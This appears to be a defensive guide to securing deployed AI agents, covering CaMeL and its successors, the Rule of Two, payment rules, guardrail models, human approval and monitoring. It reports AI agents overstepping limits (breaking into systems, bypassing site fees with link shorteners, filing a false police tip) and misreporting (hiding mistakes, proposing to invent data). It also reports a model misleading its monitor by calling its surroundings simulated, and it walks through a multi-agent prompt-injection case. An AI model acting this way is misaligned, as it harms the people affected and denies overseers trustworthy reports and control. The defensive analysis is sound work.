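CaMeL's labels have gaps too. Peters-Gill and colleagues report a finding from *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) that the interpreter can miss indirect influence. For example, if the program changes a setting only when an email contains a certain word, the setting may keep its trusted label even though the email determined its value.

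### Agents that instruct other agents

CaMeL protects a single agent, and its protection can fail when one agent gives work to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues demonstrated this with three agents, each running CaMeL without additional policies. A user asked a coordinating agent to send a colleague a Slack message summarising job applicants. A database agent fetched the records, which contained a planted instruction to email the data to an outsider. The coordinating agent kept the records away from its planning model but pasted the summary into its request to a notification agent. The notification agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, and sent both the Slack message and the email.

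Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, gives each request between agents one channel for instructions and another for data, and the interpreter keeps tool results out of the instruction channel. Across five models, the average attack success rate was 12.9 per cent without CaMeL, 0.2 per cent with CaMeL on each agent and zero with multi-CaMeL. The attacks used fixed wording, and one of the researchers also co-wrote the original CaMeL paper, but the flaw doesn't depend on the percentages. A deployer with several agents should check whether any of them pastes outside text into another's instructions.

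### Other successors to CaMeL

CaMeL checks each tool call as it happens, so a plan can run for an hour and then fail at its last step. CaMeLoT examines the whole program before anything runs. It can enforce rules about order, such as requiring approval before an agent disconnects a computer from the network. If a plan breaks a rule, the planning model receives a description of the failing path and tries again. The method simplifies loops, so it sometimes rejects a safe plan.

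*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts the idea to agents that operate a screen. The planner writes one program with branches for what might appear, and a quarantined model reports what is on the screen. If a window appears that the planner didn't foresee, the agent would presumably have no branch to follow.

Both of these require control over how the agent plans, which a deployer that bought a finished product doesn't have. Kairos, a system from Hempel and colleagues, works from outside the agent by comparing the values in each outgoing action with values from trusted sources. If it can't trace a value to one of those sources, it usually holds the action back while the agent continues on a temporary copy, and a separate model or a person later decides whether to allow the action.

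With GPT-4.1, Kairos reduced successful attacks on AgentDojo to 2.7 per cent, and the agent still completed 85.1 per cent of ordinary tasks. When Hempel and colleagues refused every doubtful action instead, the attack success rate hardly changed, but the agent completed only 42.7 per cent of ordinary tasks. The test was easier for Kairos than a real machine would be, because the simulated tools named each action and its details, while on a real machine Kairos would see only file operations and network requests. Rewritten attacks succeeded in 8.8 per cent of cases, mostly where the user had told the agent to follow the instructions in a document.

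### Meta's Rule of Two

The Rule of Two needs no new software. Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, Meta says, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in a session:

- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

The sales manager's assistant has all three properties. The planted passage reaches it through A, and the assistant then finds the salary file through B and sends it out through C. Removing any one property would stop this attack. If a task needs all three at once, Meta calls for human approval of the agent's actions or another reliable check.

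Removing A, B or C limits the manager's assistant in different ways. Without A, it reads only messages from trusted senders, so new customers have to wait, and Dana's account would still count as trusted after the criminal took it over. Without B, it can't look up the delivery date. Without C, it can write only to trusted recipients or after the manager has approved the draft. Removing C is probably the best choice, though letting the assistant write to colleagues without approval is risky, because a planted instruction could lead it to ask one of them to approve something dangerous.

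Evoke Security (2025) objects that the rule limits what agents can do and that approval shifts the burden to the user. Meta partly agrees, accepting that people may confirm a warning blindly and that approval works poorly for background work. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues add that checking a draft is easy on a desktop computer but much harder through a voice interface, and that even a careful reader can miss data hidden in invisible characters.

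Meta treats a fresh context as a new session, which leaves another gap because an agent with memory can carry a planted instruction into the new session. Hempel and colleagues cite attacks that persisted through memory files. A deployer should therefore treat anything an agent saved after reading outside text as untrusted input.

An agent can also do damage while following the rule. One that reads only trusted documents could renew a subscription or delete a live system with no attacker involved, and Meta says the rule doesn't cover mistakes or excessive privileges. The rule works best as a quick check for which agents need a closer look.

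### Security and lost work in four kinds of task

How much a defence reduces the agent's ability to complete tasks also depends on the kind of work. The table gives Hempel and colleagues' results for GPT-4.1. In each cell, the first figure is the percentage of attacks that succeeded and the second is the percentage of user tasks the agent completed while under attack.

| AgentDojo suite | No defence | Progent | CaMeL with policies | Kairos |
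|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 43 / 83 | 10 / 72 | 0 / 36 | 0 / 83 |
| Travel | 21 / 68 | 18 / 71 | 0 / 34 | 8 / 74 |
| Workspace | 35 / 28 | 11 / 42 | 0 / 54 | 0 / 60 |
| Slack messaging | 89 / 60 | 8 / 45 | 1 / 39 | 3 / 61 |

CaMeL stopped nearly every attack in all four suites, but its effect on completed tasks ranged from a loss of 47 percentage points in banking to a gain of 26 in workspace. The gain was possible because the undefended agent did so badly in workspace, where it completed neither the user's task nor the attacker's in at least 37 per cent of cases. The detector, which isn't in the table, let no attack through in travel, but the agent completed only 14 per cent of tasks there.

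These patterns don't carry over reliably between models. With Qwen3.6-35B, CaMeL lowered scores by 42 points in banking, 21 in travel, 27 in workspace and 50 in Slack, so the gain in workspace disappeared and the largest drop was in Slack. *Bounded Agents* (2026) reports that, under attack, Progent with Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed about 60 per cent of banking tasks and 88 per cent of workspace tasks, and no attack succeeded. With GPT-4.1, Progent did better in banking than in workspace.

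The large drop in task completion under CaMeL is easiest to explain in the banking suite. In 11 of its 16 tasks, the user leaves some detail of the action unspecified, according to Ma and colleagues. If the agent has to take a payee from a bill, a strict policy will refuse the payment. But users specify 13 of the 20 travel tasks completely, and CaMeL halved the completion rate there too, so unspecified details are only part of the explanation.

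Both the policies and the fixed plan contribute to the loss. Garby, Gordon and Sands report that CaMeL completed 18 of 48 banking runs with its policies switched on, about half as many as their own system. They also cite TypeGuard, another defence that tracks data, which completed 15 of 21 Slack tasks without its policies and 8 with them. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran CaMeL without policies on a set of industrial maintenance tasks, and scores still fell by an average of 21.6 points. The average drop for the two strongest models was 13.4 points, so the loss from the fixed plan may shrink as models improve.

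Most of these comparisons come from researchers with a rival system, and the results depend on the set-up. In *SecureClaw* (2026), CaMeL let none of 629 attacks through but completed 29 of 97 ordinary tasks (30 per cent), whereas Hempel and colleagues measured 38 per cent. Their tests had nobody available to approve a blocked action. A company where someone can confirm a new payee by phone would complete more tasks than these figures suggest, but it would have to pay for that person's time.

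## Checking actions before they take effect

An agent that handles invoices has to pay some of them, so a deployer can't remove every risk by narrowing the agent's access or keeping outside text away from its decisions. The deployer can also add a check between the agent's request and the payment. This check can be a fixed rule that tests the request against conditions written in advance, a second model (called a guardrail model) that assesses whether the request fits the task, or a person who approves or refuses it.

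### A rule for paying invoices

For the invoice agent, the payment system could run this rule on every request and act on the first line that applies:

```
when the agent asks to pay an invoice:
    refuse if the bank account is not on the verified list
    refuse if the payment log already contains this invoice
    hold for a person if no purchase order and delivery match it
    hold for a person if the amount is above £2,000
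    otherwise pay
```

The third line stops the subscription renewal because the renewal has no purchase order. The rule uses only the request and the company's records, so a persuasive email can't change how it applies, but it can give the wrong result if those records are wrong.

Rules can also require steps to happen in a certain order. IMDA says building a set procedure into the workflow is more robust than telling the agent to follow it. When a supplier changes banks, for example, the system could reject the new account until an employee has recorded a phone call to the supplier. The agent must not be able to create that record.

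### Three invoices for one order

Suppose a supplier delivers goods worth £1,800 and then sends three invoices for £1,800 each, with different invoice numbers but the same purchase order. Only the first is correct, but each one passes every line of the rule, because the account is verified, the invoice number is new, an order and a delivery match, and the amount is below £2,000. The company pays £5,400 for £1,800 of goods.

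OpenAI tells deployers to test for this kind of failure, in which permitted actions combine into a result nobody intended. The rule needs to take earlier payments into account:

```
    already_paid = total paid so far against this order
    hold for a person if already_paid + amount > value of the order
```

When the second invoice arrives, the total would be £3,600 against an order worth £1,800, so the system holds it.

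Somebody still has to decide which payments to add together. A total per order won't reveal that an employee split a £6,000 purchase into four orders of £1,500 to avoid the £2,000 limit. A monthly total per supplier would, but applying the limit to that total would also hold up many legitimate bills from regular suppliers. If two copies of the agent request payment at the same moment, both may read a total of zero before the system records either payment. The system therefore has to check the total and reserve the amount in one step.

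### Where the rule has to sit

OpenAI advises placing each control as close as possible to the effect it limits. A test of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, shows why. Its auto mode uses a guardrail model to review actions that would otherwise need the user's approval. File edits inside the project skip this review because programmers can normally inspect and reverse them. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave the agent 128 maintenance requests, such as cancelling a stale computing job, and placed other people's jobs and files near the ones it was allowed to touch.

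When the usual command for cancelling a job was missing, the agent sometimes edited the file that listed the jobs, which had the same effect. Of 253 actions that changed something, 93 were file edits that skipped the review, and 51 of those were unsafe. The agent made these edits because the tool was available, not to evade the review.

The invoice agent could do the same. If the rule is in its "pay invoice" tool, but the agent can also write to the payments file sent to the bank each night, the rule covers only one of two ways to make a payment. A rule in the system that releases the money covers both.

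A different weakness of allow lists is that people write the entries too broadly. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), almost half of active command-line users had written their own rules for approving commands automatically. Many of these rules allowed any code written in a language such as Python, and so in practice almost any action. Auto mode ignores such rules while it is on.

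### How a guardrail model judges a payment

A guardrail model typically receives the task, the deployer's policy, some history and the proposed action, and returns a verdict. Suppose a clerk asks the agent to process a stationery invoice. While reading the mailbox, the agent finds a renewal notice and proposes to pay £600 to a software company. The policy requires a manager to approve new commitments. Even without a rule about renewals, the guardrail model can block the payment because it is unrelated to stationery.

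The harness can enforce that verdict, but the verdict is still a model's judgement. OpenAI therefore treats review by a model as advisory, and wants it backed by a firmer control wherever an effect must not happen automatically.

Developers disagree about how much history to give the reviewer. *StepGuard* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a small guardrail model of the same name, trained to check actions before they take effect. The model receives the user's request, the list of tools, and every earlier action with its result. The reviewer in Claude Code receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't persuade the reviewer to approve an action, and removes tool results because hostile text usually arrives in them. Putting this material back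 made the reviewer worse at catching overeager actions.

The drawback is that the reviewer can't determine where a detail came from. If the user never named a particular job, the reviewer can't distinguish a job the agent looked up from one it invented. An invoice agent's reviewer would have the same problem with a supplier's account number, which is a good reason to check account numbers with a fixed rule instead.

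Zheng and colleagues trained StepGuard partly on sets of simulated runs that are identical until one takes a harmful action and the others take safe ones. This teaches the model to judge the action instead of distrusting a particular tool. StepGuard cut successful attacks by 77.3 per cent on two benchmarks of planted instructions, while the agent's task completion rate fell by 2.8 percentage points.

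In their comparison with other guardrail models, one called AgentDoG classified 88.7 per cent of finished runs correctly on one benchmark, but only 53.7 per cent of individual proposed actions on another. The two figures aren't strictly comparable because the benchmarks differ, but a deployer that wants to stop actions should ask a vendor how accurately its model classifies individual proposed actions. It should also ask which fields the vendor tested, since accuracy can change in a new field.

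Some guardrails check only messages. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Uber that checks a customer's message before the agent receives it and the agent's reply before the customer does. On Uber's own benchmark, it wrongly approved 4.7 per cent of cases, compared with 25.0 per cent for a generic guardrail. But it could miss an agent that issues the wrong refund and then sends an acceptable reply. Uber's shadow mode is a useful way to introduce a guardrail. The guardrail first records what it would have blocked without blocking anything, so the deployer can correct it before it turns away real customers.

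### Nine real alarms among 209

Suppose a company's agents take 10,000 actions a day, of which 10 are harmful. A guardrail model catches 90 per cent of harmful actions and wrongly flags 2 per cent of harmless ones. Those rates sound good, but the daily result is less impressive:

- It catches 9 of the 10 harmful actions and misses 1.
- It flags 2 per cent of the 9,990 harmless actions, which is about 200.
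- It therefore raises about 209 alarms, of which 9 are real, or roughly 1 in 23.

Spending two minutes on each alarm would take a person about seven hours a day. They would find nothing wrong 22 times out of 23, and would probably start to expect false alarms. Most of the alarms are false because harmful actions are rare. If 1,000 of the 10,000 actions were harmful, the same model would raise 1,080 alarms, and 900 would be real.

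A single accuracy figure doesn't show how often a model misses harmful actions or raises false alarms. A model that approved everything would be right about 99.9 per cent of the company's actions and would stop none of the harmful ones. A deployer needs the miss rate, the false-alarm rate and an estimate of how common harmful actions are.

### Error rates from real use

Anthropic's published figures for auto mode show that the reviewer blocked 0.4 per cent of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic staff. It missed 17 per cent of 52 real actions in which the agent went beyond what an employee wanted. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 30 per cent.

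The reviewer works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. Actions it flags go to the second, where the same model reasons before deciding. The table applies Anthropic's rates to the company with 10 harmful actions a day.

| Reviewer | False alarms a day | Harmful actions caught | Harmful actions missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 200 | 9.0 | 1.0 |
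| Auto mode, first stage only | 849 | 9.3 | 0.7 |
| Auto mode, both stages | 40 | 8.3 | 1.7 |

The second stage removes about 800 false alarms a day but lets through one more harmful action. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much disruption a false alarm causes and how much harm a missed action could do. In Claude Code, a false alarm usually causes little disruption, because the agent gets the reason for the block and tries a safer approach. Claude Code asks a person to step in only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. A company that sent every alarm to its accounts department could not manage 849 a day, but 1.7 misses a day would be far worse for a company where a single one could cost £1 million.

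In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but misread the user's consent. For example, one user said "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the reviewer took this as permission to overwrite the project's history. A reviewer checking an invoice agent could make the same mistake with "sort out the software bill", which might not authorise a renewal.

The reviewer's miss rate varies widely with the test. In the maintenance tasks that Ji and colleagues designed, it missed 70.3 per cent of the unsafe actions it examined and wrongly blocked 31.9 per cent of the safe ones. Ji and colleagues stress that their requests were deliberately ambiguous and that their figures don't contradict Anthropic's. Clearer wording did not consistently improve the results, so a deployer can't assume that careful instructions would solve the problem. On attacks devised by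 Apollo Research, a safety company, the reviewer missed 12 per cent before Anthropic strengthened it against them and 7 per cent afterwards.

Auto mode has changed since Ji and colleagues tested it, so the 17 and 70 per cent figures may both be out of date. A company couldn't learn much about its own invoice agent from either figure anyway. It would learn more by collecting a few hundred of the agent's past actions, adding harmful ones that the finance team considers realistic, and counting both kinds of error.

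### When a command hides its effect

Even a careful reviewer can't judge an action without knowing its context. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a standard command that clears out old files and rebuilds a program. Depending on a file in the project, the command may delete temporary files or the source code. A reviewer that reads only the command can't tell which it will delete.

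Wu and colleagues built 102 tasks in which an ordinary-looking command caused hidden damage, and paired each with a harmless version that had the same request and command. When their reviewing model was given only the conversation, it blocked the command in 61.8 per cent of the harmless versions, and 17.6 per cent of the dangerous tasks still ended in harm.

They then gave the reviewer a short report of what the command did. Their system, Caper, first runs the command in an isolated container with no network access and records which files changed, which secrets the command read and which connections it attempted. If the reviewer approves, the changes stay. Otherwise the system restores the earlier state and gives the agent the reason. With this report, wrong blocks fell to 1.0 per cent and harm to 7.8 per cent. When the model had to predict the effects instead, harm fell further, to 3.9 per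 cent, but the model still blocked 61.8 per cent of the harmless twins.

The researchers tested their own system, with one run per task and no attacker who knew about it. A malicious program could act harmlessly while being observed and do its damage later. With the report, a weaker reviewing model blocked far fewer harmless commands, but harm rose from 25.5 to 33.3 per cent.

Before sending a bank transfer, a payment system can prepare a preview from its own records, showing the account holder's name, when the account details last changed, and how much the company has already paid against the order. Those facts would help both a guardrail model and a person judge the payment better. The preview is useful because a company cannot test a transfer by sending the money and taking it back.

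### Which actions need a person

IMDA recommends human approval for high-stakes actions, irreversible actions and unusual behaviour, and suggests letting users add their own limits. Its examples of irreversible actions include making payments and sending communications. Applied literally, the recommendation would require a person to approve all 400 of the invoice agent's daily payments. At one minute each, this would take almost seven hours a day, mostly spent on routine bills.

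The deployer has to be more selective about which actions to refer to a person. For the invoice agent, a reasonable list would be new commitments, changes to bank details, first payments to a supplier, payments above the limit, and any email with a contract attached. Fixed rules can detect most of these, so referral doesn't depend on the agent's judgement. A guardrail model can refer other cases that look odd.

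Organisations also have to decide what happens when no approver is available. IMDA recommends refusing the action by default, both in that case and when an agent attempts a new kind of action that no approval policy covers. Claude Code does something similar in unattended scheduled runs. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) explains that if an action matches a rule requiring approval, the run waits until someone opens it and answers. Waiting is safe, but a payment held all weekend may incur a late fee, so the list of approvers needs a deputy.

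### What the approver should be shown

OpenAI wants reviewers to receive the proposed effect, the affected resource and the destination. A prompt such as "The agent wants to use the payments tool. Allow?" gives them almost nothing to judge. For the renewal, a useful request might read: "Pay £600 to the signing-software company. There is no purchase order. This starts a new 12-month contract. The original task was to process a stationery invoice."

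IMDA similarly prefers short requests that state the risk clearly over long logs. It also suggests matching the approver's response to the decision. A yes or no is enough for simple database access, but an approver may need to edit a complicated plan, and a high-risk action may justify requiring a written reason.

Tencent's coding agent, CodeBuddy, explains complicated commands in plain language before asking for approval, which helps people who can't read the commands themselves. But if the agent that proposed the action also writes the explanation, any misunderstanding of the task will carry over into the explanation, which will read just as fluently. The amount, payee and contract terms shown to the approver should therefore come from the systems that hold them.

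The approver also needs to understand the subject. IMDA gives the example of people who have an agent write software but can't judge whether the code is sound. X0PA, a company whose agents rank job candidates, trains its customers' staff to look for cases the agents often misread, such as unusual career paths. A recruiter who sees only a low score would have little reason to question it.

### How often people catch a dangerous action

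Users of Claude Code approved 93 per cent of permission prompts according to Anthropic's first post on auto mode, and 97 per cent according to its August post. A high approval rate doesn't by itself show that users are careless, because if only 1 action in 1,000 is harmful, a perfect approver would approve 99.9 per cent of them.

A controlled study that Anthropic commissioned is more informative. A research company recruited 1,053 paid testers for what they believed was a coding study. Partway through each session, a permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if approved. Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused it. Auto mode's reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands (89 per cent).

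The testers refused about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. Consent fatigue (also called approval fatigue), which NIST warns about, could explain the decline. So could automation bias, which MDDI defines as over-trusting an automated system that has been reliable in the past. Neither explains why testers already missed about five in six dangerous commands early in the session, so reducing the number of prompts would not be enough.

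Anthropic published the study to justify making auto mode the default, and the artificial test environment probably made people look worse than they are, because a deleted database would have no consequences for them. An accountant who has to explain a missing £40,000 may read more carefully. Still, the gap between 13.6 and 89 per cent is too large to dismiss for these reasons. Testers stopped only 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed, so having the same people approve commands after auto mode would have added little.

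Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Of those with manual approval, 6.3 per cent included a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker because users chose their own mode, possibly to suit the task, and a model graded the harm.

Many people avoid the prompts altogether. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks switched off. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports an earlier Anthropic study, which found that new users approve everything automatically in about 20 per cent of sessions and that users grant more autonomy as they gain experience. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* adds that experienced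 users interrupt the agent more often when something looks unusual, though The Decoder describes that increase as small. These users now watch the work instead of approving each step, which helps only if they can intervene before the damage happens.

### Fewer approvals, and how far to trust them

Claude Code users reject 39 per cent of the plans it presents but only 3 per cent of individual permission requests. This is the best evidence for asking for approval less often and about bigger decisions. Some of the plan rejections surely reflect taste rather than danger, but they show that people read plans and are willing to say no.

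Terminal 3, a data privacy company in Hong Kong, applies this idea to its payroll. IMDA reports that before each monthly run, the human resources director signs an authorisation that lists the employee records the agent may use, limits expense claims, and caps the total transfer at base salaries plus a margin. Secure hardware outside the agent then blocks anything that exceeds these terms. The director makes one careful decision a month, which a fixed rule applies to every payment. An overpayment smaller than the margin could still get through, so the margin should be small.

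For the invoice agent, a manager who examines ten unusual payments for five minutes each will probably do more good than one who clicks through 400, and will spend less time.

Even so, a deployer shouldn't rely on approval alone where a mistake would be unacceptable. Approvers see only payments above the £2,000 limit, so a fraudster who knows the limit can send invoices for £1,900. Approvers can also be rushed, or reluctant to refuse a senior colleague. The daily limit should therefore still apply to approved payments. Anthropic applies a similar principle in auto mode, whose reviewer is designed never to approve sending code or secrets outside the company, even if the user asks. To send them, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

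Careful human review is still useful, and Anthropic recommends it for high-stakes changes to live systems. It describes auto mode as a replacement for having no checks, or for approvals that nobody reads. An employer can't get staff to review approvals carefully just by telling them to concentrate.

One of the four parts of Singapore's framework calls on organisations to "make humans meaningfully accountable". For approvals, this means choosing the right checkpoints, training the approvers and auditing whether they remain effective. Employees are commonly asked to approve hundreds of actions without the time or information to judge them, then blamed when one goes wrong. That arrangement does not make them meaningfully accountable, and the fault lies mainly with whoever designed the approval step.

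To audit approvers, IMDA suggests tracking how often they reject or change an agent's actions, how quickly they respond, and whether anyone's decisions differ sharply from their colleagues'. A low rejection rate could mean that approvers aren't checking carefully or that the agent makes few mistakes. For a clearer test, a deployer could copy the controlled study and occasionally insert a fake request that should be refused, with the payment system set to ignore any approval. If approvers miss most of these requests, the approval step isn't working.

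### When the requester is the wrong approver

Coding agents usually direct their questions to the person who gave them the task. This makes sense when the question is what that person meant, for example whether "old files" includes last month's drafts, but less sense when it is whether the company should allow the action.

The clerk who asked the agent to clear a backlog of invoices may approve the software renewal because that is the quickest way to finish. The clerk may also lack the authority to sign a contract, and being asked by the agent doesn't grant it. If a forged email has already convinced the clerk that a supplier has changed banks, asking the clerk to confirm the new account won't catch the fraud. And if the clerk is dishonest, the approval is worthless, as the founder's would have been in Anthropic's simulation, where he wanted a payment to himself removed from the accounts.

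Companies addressed this problem long before AI through separation of duties, where no one person can both start and complete a sensitive transaction. OpenAI's example applies the same principle to a coding agent, which can propose a fix but not release it. For invoices, the clerk could start the task, the agent could prepare the payment, a budget holder could approve any new commitment, and someone else could confirm changes to bank details.

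The payment system should enforce this by comparing identities. The agent's request should identify the person who started the task, and the system should refuse approval from that person or any agent working for them. Otherwise a clerk could have one agent prepare a payment and another approve it, and the log would show two names even though one person made the decision.

Separation can fail if the two people collude, or if the second signs whatever the first recommends, especially if the only description of the payment comes from the first. The approver should therefore get the invoice and the order directly from the company's records. A business with three employees may not have a suitable second person for every payment. It could require the second signature only for new suppliers and changed bank details, and have the owner or an outside bookkeeper check the other payments against the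 bank statement each week. This check happens after the money has gone, so the payment limits have to be low enough for the business to survive a week of bad payments.

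## Monitoring agents, stopping them and undoing damage

Some harmful actions will pass every check. The deployer then has to notice them, stop the agent and repair what damage it can. The sooner it notices, the more it can usually repair. To do this, it needs a record of what the agent did, a way to find the harmful actions in that record, and a way to halt work that another system may already have taken over.

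### What to record about each action

OpenAI's minimum record covers who started the task, which agent acted, what the task was, the tool and destination, any approval or rule that applied, the result, and what changed. Suppose the invoice agent tries to renew the signing software on Monday, and the payment system holds the request. By the time the agent tries again on Tuesday, someone has switched off the rule about purchase orders by mistake.

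| Field | Monday | Tuesday |
|---|---|---|
| Who asked | Accounts clerk | Accounts clerk |
| Agent | Invoice agent | Invoice agent |
| Task | Process a stationery invoice | Process a stationery invoice |
| Tool and action | Payment system, pay £600 | Payment system, pay £600 |
| Destination | Signing-software company | Signing-software company |
| Approval or rule | Held, no purchase order | No rule applied, nobody approved |
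| Result | No money sent | Bank confirms payment, contract renewed |

The two renewals would look identical in a log with only the first five rows. An investigator can see from the last two rows that Monday's attempt did no damage and that Tuesday's payment needs undoing. Monday's attempt still deserves attention because the agent went beyond its task, but nobody has to contact the supplier about it.

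This distinction saves a lot of work when there are many alerts. *Global AI companies investigating tens of thousands of security incidents* (News, 2026), which relays Axios reporting based on unnamed sources, says that the incidents under review at OpenAI and Anthropic include both successful and failed attempts to get past guardrails, and that most are not known to have caused harm outside the companies.

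Taking the result from the bank's own log also helps to prevent double payments. If the connection drops after the bank receives a payment request, the harness may record an error even though the payment went through, and an agent that retries will then pay twice.

A failed task can also hide harm that the agent has already done. Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI*, a Romanian news report on six incidents that OpenAI disclosed, describes a model that uploaded a photograph to the internet without the user's permission to run an image search. The search failed even though the upload succeeded, so a log entry reading "image search failed" would have omitted the disclosure.

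### Log volume and privacy

If the invoice agent takes 12 actions for each of its 400 daily invoices, it produces 4,800 records a day. At one kilobyte each, they take up less than 5 megabytes. Storing the model's full input at each step might take a hundred times as much space, which is still affordable for one agent. Reviewing the records is harder, because a person who spent one minute on each action would need 80 hours to get through a single day's records.

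Logging the full text of everything the agent reads also creates a privacy problem. The log becomes a second copy of the company's contracts and bank details, and probably more people can open it than the originals. OpenAI recommends keeping references and details of each decision while minimising or redacting sensitive content. For an invoice, the log could hold the invoice number and a digital fingerprint of the file. The fingerprint would show whether the file had been changed later.

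A log that contains only references may not explain why an agent did something. A reasonable compromise is to keep the short records for a long time and the full text, which only a few people can open, for a shorter period. That period has to be longer than problems take to surface. Anthropic discovered some of its incidents only after months, and a company that deleted transcripts after 30 days would have had little left to examine.

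### Why the agent can't keep its own log

An agent with write access to its log can delete entries, as the patching agent did with the firewall logs, or add false ones. An agent's summary of its work is no substitute for a log, because even an agent that never touches the log may give a misleading account. According to Mediafax, some instances of GPT-5.6 Sol wrote instructions to hide mistakes into their working summaries. One had failed to find some historical data, and proposed inventing plausible values and telling the user only if asked. OpenAI detected this kind of behaviour in 2.15 per cent of the summaries it monitored while training that model, and in 0.27 per cent for GPT-6 Astra. These figures come from training, so the rate in a company's deployment could be quite different.

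People can disable logs by accident too. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a setting, meant only for internal use, that stopped Anthropic's safety filters from blocking messages on its human feedback platforms. It also stopped the logging, so flagged messages never reached a reviewer. This case involved conversations rather than agent actions, but a deployer could easily make the same mistake when turning off a guardrail for a test. Blocking and logging should have separate switches, and an alarm should sound if the payment system records 400 payments and the agent's log is empty.

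### What a rule can detect and what needs a reader

Fixed rules work well when software can count or match the warning sign. They can flag a connection to a new web address, a tenth refused request in an hour, or a payment with no log entry. In one scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate, a small flaw makes a group of agents keep replanning and passing vague subtasks to one another until the system runs short of resources. A cap on tool calls per task would catch that early, without anyone having to interpret the agents' messages.

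Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes Claude models that exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, bypassed restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits in a web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal.

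A rule can flag link shorteners by their addresses, once someone knows to list them. It is harder to detect an agent getting around a fee for data. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* explains that one state agency's public dashboard gives every visitor an access token, which Claude Mythos 5 used to query the database without paying. This could look much like ordinary dashboard use to a network monitor, so someone has to review what the agent was trying to do.

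Millions of transcripts have to be read by another model, and the agent's own reasoning can mislead that model. Anthropic tested a monitor that reads transcripts after the event on three of its cybersecurity incidents. The monitor flagged about 1 per cent of Mythos 5's actions, because Mythos 5 kept writing that its surroundings were simulated. When Anthropic removed this reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50 per cent.

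Removing the reasoning isn't always an improvement. In the incident with the internal research model, the monitor would probably have missed the break-in if the model's reasoning had not mentioned the harm. A deployer could run the monitor twice, once with the agent's reasoning and once without it, and investigate if either run raises an alarm. This costs about twice as much and produces more false alarms.

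Results for Claude Code's auto mode, which reviews actions beforehand, varied just as widely. It would have blocked 66 per cent of Mythos 5's actions, 55 per cent of Opus 4.7's and only 7 per cent of the internal model's. Mythos 5 often responded to a block by trying something similar, so repeated blocks should raise an alarm. These runs lasted between about 10 and 34 hours, so even an hourly check could have interrupted them.

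Monitors need testing like any other guardrail. Kumari reports in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* that OpenAI tests its monitors against recorded and simulated incidents, including some in which agents try to evade or disable the monitor. A deployer can likewise test its monitors by replaying its own past incidents.

### How long discovery takes

| Incident | Happened | Discovered | Delay |
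|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI model used access keys that people had left exposed online | 15 May | Ten days later | 10 days |
| OpenAI model inserted unrelated instructions into its own summaries | 18 July | 9 August | 22 days |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 sent police a false tip | 18 July | 28 September | 72 days |
| Early Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems during a test | January | August | About 7 months |

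The false tip went to the Philadelphia police, who supplied both of its dates and called the delay "unacceptable". Haiku had been working through example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, one of which concerned an unsolved homicide. It filled in the form as a witness who had seen someone matching the suspect's description near a street named on the page, although the page described no suspect. Its instructions prohibited logging in or sharing personal information, but not submitting forms. Search Engine Journal reports that the department's system marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to investigators. That filter limited the damage, since nothing at Anthropic had stopped the submission.

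The seven-month delay occurred partly because Anthropic's July review relied on an agent to search the transcripts and so missed a batch of records. Anthropic noticed the gap in August while collecting records for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. It then widened the search from about 141,000 transcripts to about 481 million. Software selected the 9.2 million (about 2 per cent) that showed signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude read those. This search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious.

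The second search was more reliable because it started from a much larger set and found the known cases, which partly tested the method. But it could find only what its filter and reader looked for. Anthropic reported the results on 9 September, and the false tip came to light 19 days later. This does not contradict the results, because Anthropic rates that case as much less severe, but a search designed for break-ins may well miss a fabricated witness statement.

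An ordinary deployer has far fewer transcripts to search, but often has nobody assigned to search them. It should compare the number of runs it has reviewed with an independent count, such as the provider's bill, to make sure no batch is missing. It should also check more often where damage can build up faster. An invoice agent with a limit of £250,000 a day could pay out £18 million if it went wrong every day for 72 days.

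### Stopping an agent that has passed its work on

Stopping an agent ends its activity, while revoking its authority cancels the credentials that let it, or a service acting for it, use other systems. OpenAI treats these as separate operations. A token that another service already holds may remain valid after the task ends, and revoking a credential doesn't stop work already under way.

Suppose that at 2 pm the invoice agent passes 60 payments to a scheduling service, with a token that lets the service send them until 6 pm. The service sends 12 urgent payments immediately and queues the other 48 for 5 pm. At 2.20 pm a clerk notices that some invoices appear twice.

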